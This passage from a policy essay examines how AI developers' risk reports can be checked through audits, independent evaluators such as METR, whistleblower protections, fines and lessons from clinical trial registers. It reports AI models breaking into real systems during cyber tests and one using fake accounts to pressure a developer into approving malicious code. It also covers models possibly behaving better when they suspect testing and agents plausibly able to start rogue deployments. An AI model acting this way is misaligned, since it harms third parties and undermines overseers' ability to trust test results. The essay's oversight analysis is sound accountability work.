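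Auditors can also use logs to detect selective reporting. Every safety test uses computing time, so the company's systems should have a record of each one. An auditor who finds four sets of cyber tests in the logs but only three in the model report can ask about the fourth.

Illinois's annual independent audits, the first that any American state requires, begin on 1 January 2028. By then the example company will have trained and released its model, so an auditor could examine the run only through surviving records. Annual audits are a good way to check whether a company generally keeps its promises, but they are too slow to catch a problem in the 92 days between when the company's staff first use the model and when it is released.

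The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

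AI evaluators have only some of this independence. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free model access and tokens from developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult because evaluators can't work without access, and the developer decides who gets it. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would help more than any rule about fees.

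### Mistakes nobody intended

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an honest error. In July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January.

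Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious. METR's involvement had improved the public account before METR read the missing transcripts, because someone had to assemble a complete set. But one Claude model was largely checking the work of other Claude models, so an outsider should still read a random sample of the transcripts.

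A report is much harder to check when the model may have behaved differently because it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

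Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the improvement could come from better training or from models noticing that they are in a test. A model report could therefore give the improved score accurately and still mislead readers about how the model behaves outside tests. The best available check is to compare test results with logs of ordinary work, which is another reason to want reports on internal use.

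### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative public check on a developer's report so far concerns Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. It claims, for example, that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

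Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on the internal version of the report, which includes passages the public can't read, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions before publication.

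METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Readers told only that the two agreed on the level of risk would not know how little METR relied on Anthropic's reasoning.

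It is hard to be confident in Anthropic's claim about unnoticed severe misalignment, partly because its four lines of evidence may not be independent. They are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". If each independently cut the odds to a third of their previous value, the four together would cut them to 1/81. But if models behave well mainly when they suspect a test, several of the four could fail together, and the combined evidence would be far weaker.

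Limited capability is also a reason that won't hold for long. Mythos 5 is one of the two main models in the August report. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June, before its release, and could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

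Examples in the withheld passages changed METR's view on one important point, leading its reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made the company look better, whatever the reason for each one. Outsiders know this only because METR read both versions and Anthropic let it publish the conclusion.

Anthropic also deserves credit for what it did publish. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, discusses the mistakes Anthropic admits, such as running agents without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. It also notes that the trust helping to govern Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of Anthropic's report but had not.

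Anthropic gave METR much better access for its second review, published on 5 November, sharing a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that models in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR says that even with this access, much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted could support more than one interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

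Both reviews were late. The first, by METR, covers models dated 15 July but came out 97 days later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Since October, a METR team has had what Anthropic calls employee-like access, which should shorten the delay if the team can publish while a model is still new.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that better access is enough. She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She is right about the conclusions of these reports. An auditor can establish that a monitor caught 46 of 50 planted acts of sabotage, but can't certify in the same way that the remaining risk is "low". A report should therefore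 contain as many checkable claims as possible, and readers should treat its overall verdict as the company's opinion.

### Four companies at once

METR has also compared companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For this pilot assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared unpublished information, such as how it used them.

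METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. That conclusion depended on unreleased models and how companies used them, so no public model report could have supported it. Testing several companies' models in the same period also makes it harder for one company to dismiss a bad result as an oddity of the test.

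The assessment was voluntary, and its terms favoured the companies. They could redact claims or withdraw without any announcement, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of the document. METR says that, apart from exceptions it marks, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. But if companies can withdraw unannounced, readers can't tell whether only four started or a fifth dropped out. A regulator could fix this by announcing the participants in advance. The assessment also covered whole companies, so it couldn't confirm the entries in a report on one training run.

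### Employees and fines

When a company's report is false, some of its employees usually know. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But it covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in the data centre who knows that the compute figure is false would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of the law to the government. Rules for training run reports should protect anyone who contributes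 to one, including contractors. Even then, whistleblowers could not reveal a flaw that every test missed, because nobody at the company would know about it.

Fines for false statements have gaps too. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misrepresenting whether they follow their own frameworks. It sensibly exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, since a company shouldn't be fined for an honest forecast that turns out wrong. But a false compute figure may fall outside both prohibitions because it isn't obviously a statement about risk.

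The $1 million maximum is also small compared with the $53 million that the example company would save by hiding a problem to avoid an 11-day pause. The EU's fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover also apply to a company that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. Fines that large could deter lying if the other checks make discovery reasonably likely.

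### Comparing one report with the next

Comparing successive reports on one model is an easy way to check them, because each report limits what the company can plausibly claim later. Charnock and colleagues make this point about internal use, where outsiders can assess a company's later claims against its earlier disclosures.

The comparison only works if readers can see what changed. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 while METR was reviewing it, so METR (2026) reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately and listed how its two reviews differed. Thresholds can change as well. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research. It rightly discloses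 this near the start of the new report, because a reader who compared only the two verdicts wouldn't know that the standard had changed.

### What clinical trial registers achieved

Medicine has tested this kind of comparison for two decades through public registers that hold both the plans and the results of clinical trials. In 2005 the leading medical journals began to refuse to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The number of trials on the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose by 73% between May and October of that year. A 2007 US law then required sponsors of many trials to post results, generally within a year of collecting the data for the main outcome.

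Registration seems to have made researchers report trial results more honestly. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the register opened, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. In 12 of those 25, the treatment did show a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers could have presented as the main result if they hadn't already named a different one. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but nobody can say how much, because ordinary care also improved over time, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

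Researchers don't always follow the plans they register. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials, of which 147 were properly registered. In 31% of those 147, the published main outcome differed from the registered one. They could tell which way the change worked in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

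Editors didn't reliably catch such changes either. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 new trials in five leading journals against their plans and wrote to the journals about 58 of them. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Whoever receives a training run report therefore has to assign someone to compare it with the plan.

Four further studies measured how often sponsors reported results at all.

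- Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*
- DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*
- Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with Requirement to Report Results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*
- Turner and colleagues (2013), in *Publication Rate for Funded Studies from a Major UK Health Research Funder*

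| Study | Pressure on sponsors | Projects | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson: US trials ending 2008 to 2012 | Fines possible, never imposed | 13,327 | 13% within a year; 38% by September 2013 |
| DeVito: US trials due by September 2019 | Clearer rules, still no fines | 4,209 | 41% on time; 64% eventually |
| Goldacre: EU trials due by early 2018 | Little enforcement | 7,274 | 50% (commercial sponsors 68%, others 11%) |
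| Turner: British research programme, to 2011 | Funder held back part of the grant | 628 | 93% published in full; only two projects submitted no report |

The British result doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because the funder also ran the journal and the study counted late publications as well as timely ones. Still, the difference from the unenforced American law is very large. Maruani, Boutron and colleagues tested a much gentler method in a randomised trial, *Impact of Sending Email Reminders* (2014). Six months after the emails were sent, 24% of overdue trials whose sponsors got a reminder had posted results, compared with 14% of those whose sponsors didn't.

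Sponsors responded best when something they wanted, either publication or the last part of a grant, depended on the report. The EU Code applies the same principle at release, since the model report is due before a signatory puts the model on the market. There is no equivalent for checkpoint or internal-use reports.

### Where the comparison fails

Registering a test in advance stops researchers from choosing their favourite result afterwards, but it can't correct a misleading result. An AI model, unlike a drug in a trial, may recognise that it is being tested, which could distort the result.

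An AI developer testing for a dangerous ability usually hopes to find nothing, and lazy testing makes that result more likely. A drug company has the opposite incentive, because it usually hopes to find an effect and a sloppy trial makes a real effect harder to see. A plan for a training run therefore has to state how hard the testers will try, as well as what they will measure.

Trial registers are public, so volunteers could do much of the checking described above. Much of a report filed before training would be confidential, so a regulator with limited staff would have to make the comparison. There are also only a handful of frontier training runs each year, compared with thousands of drug trials, so patterns like the fall from 17 in 30 to 2 in 25 may take many years to appear in AI. They may not appear at all if developers' methods change too quickly for runs to be compared.

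Medicine's deadline is far too slow as well. A year after the example run's pre-training ends would be June 2028, eight months after release.

DeVito and colleagues' research group runs a public website that names clinical trial sponsors with overdue results. An AI regulator could easily do the same by publishing a list of overdue reports, with the company, the milestone and the number of days late, while keeping the reports' contents confidential. If the example company's first internal-use report were due on 15 July and hadn't arrived, the public could see by the 16th that it was late.
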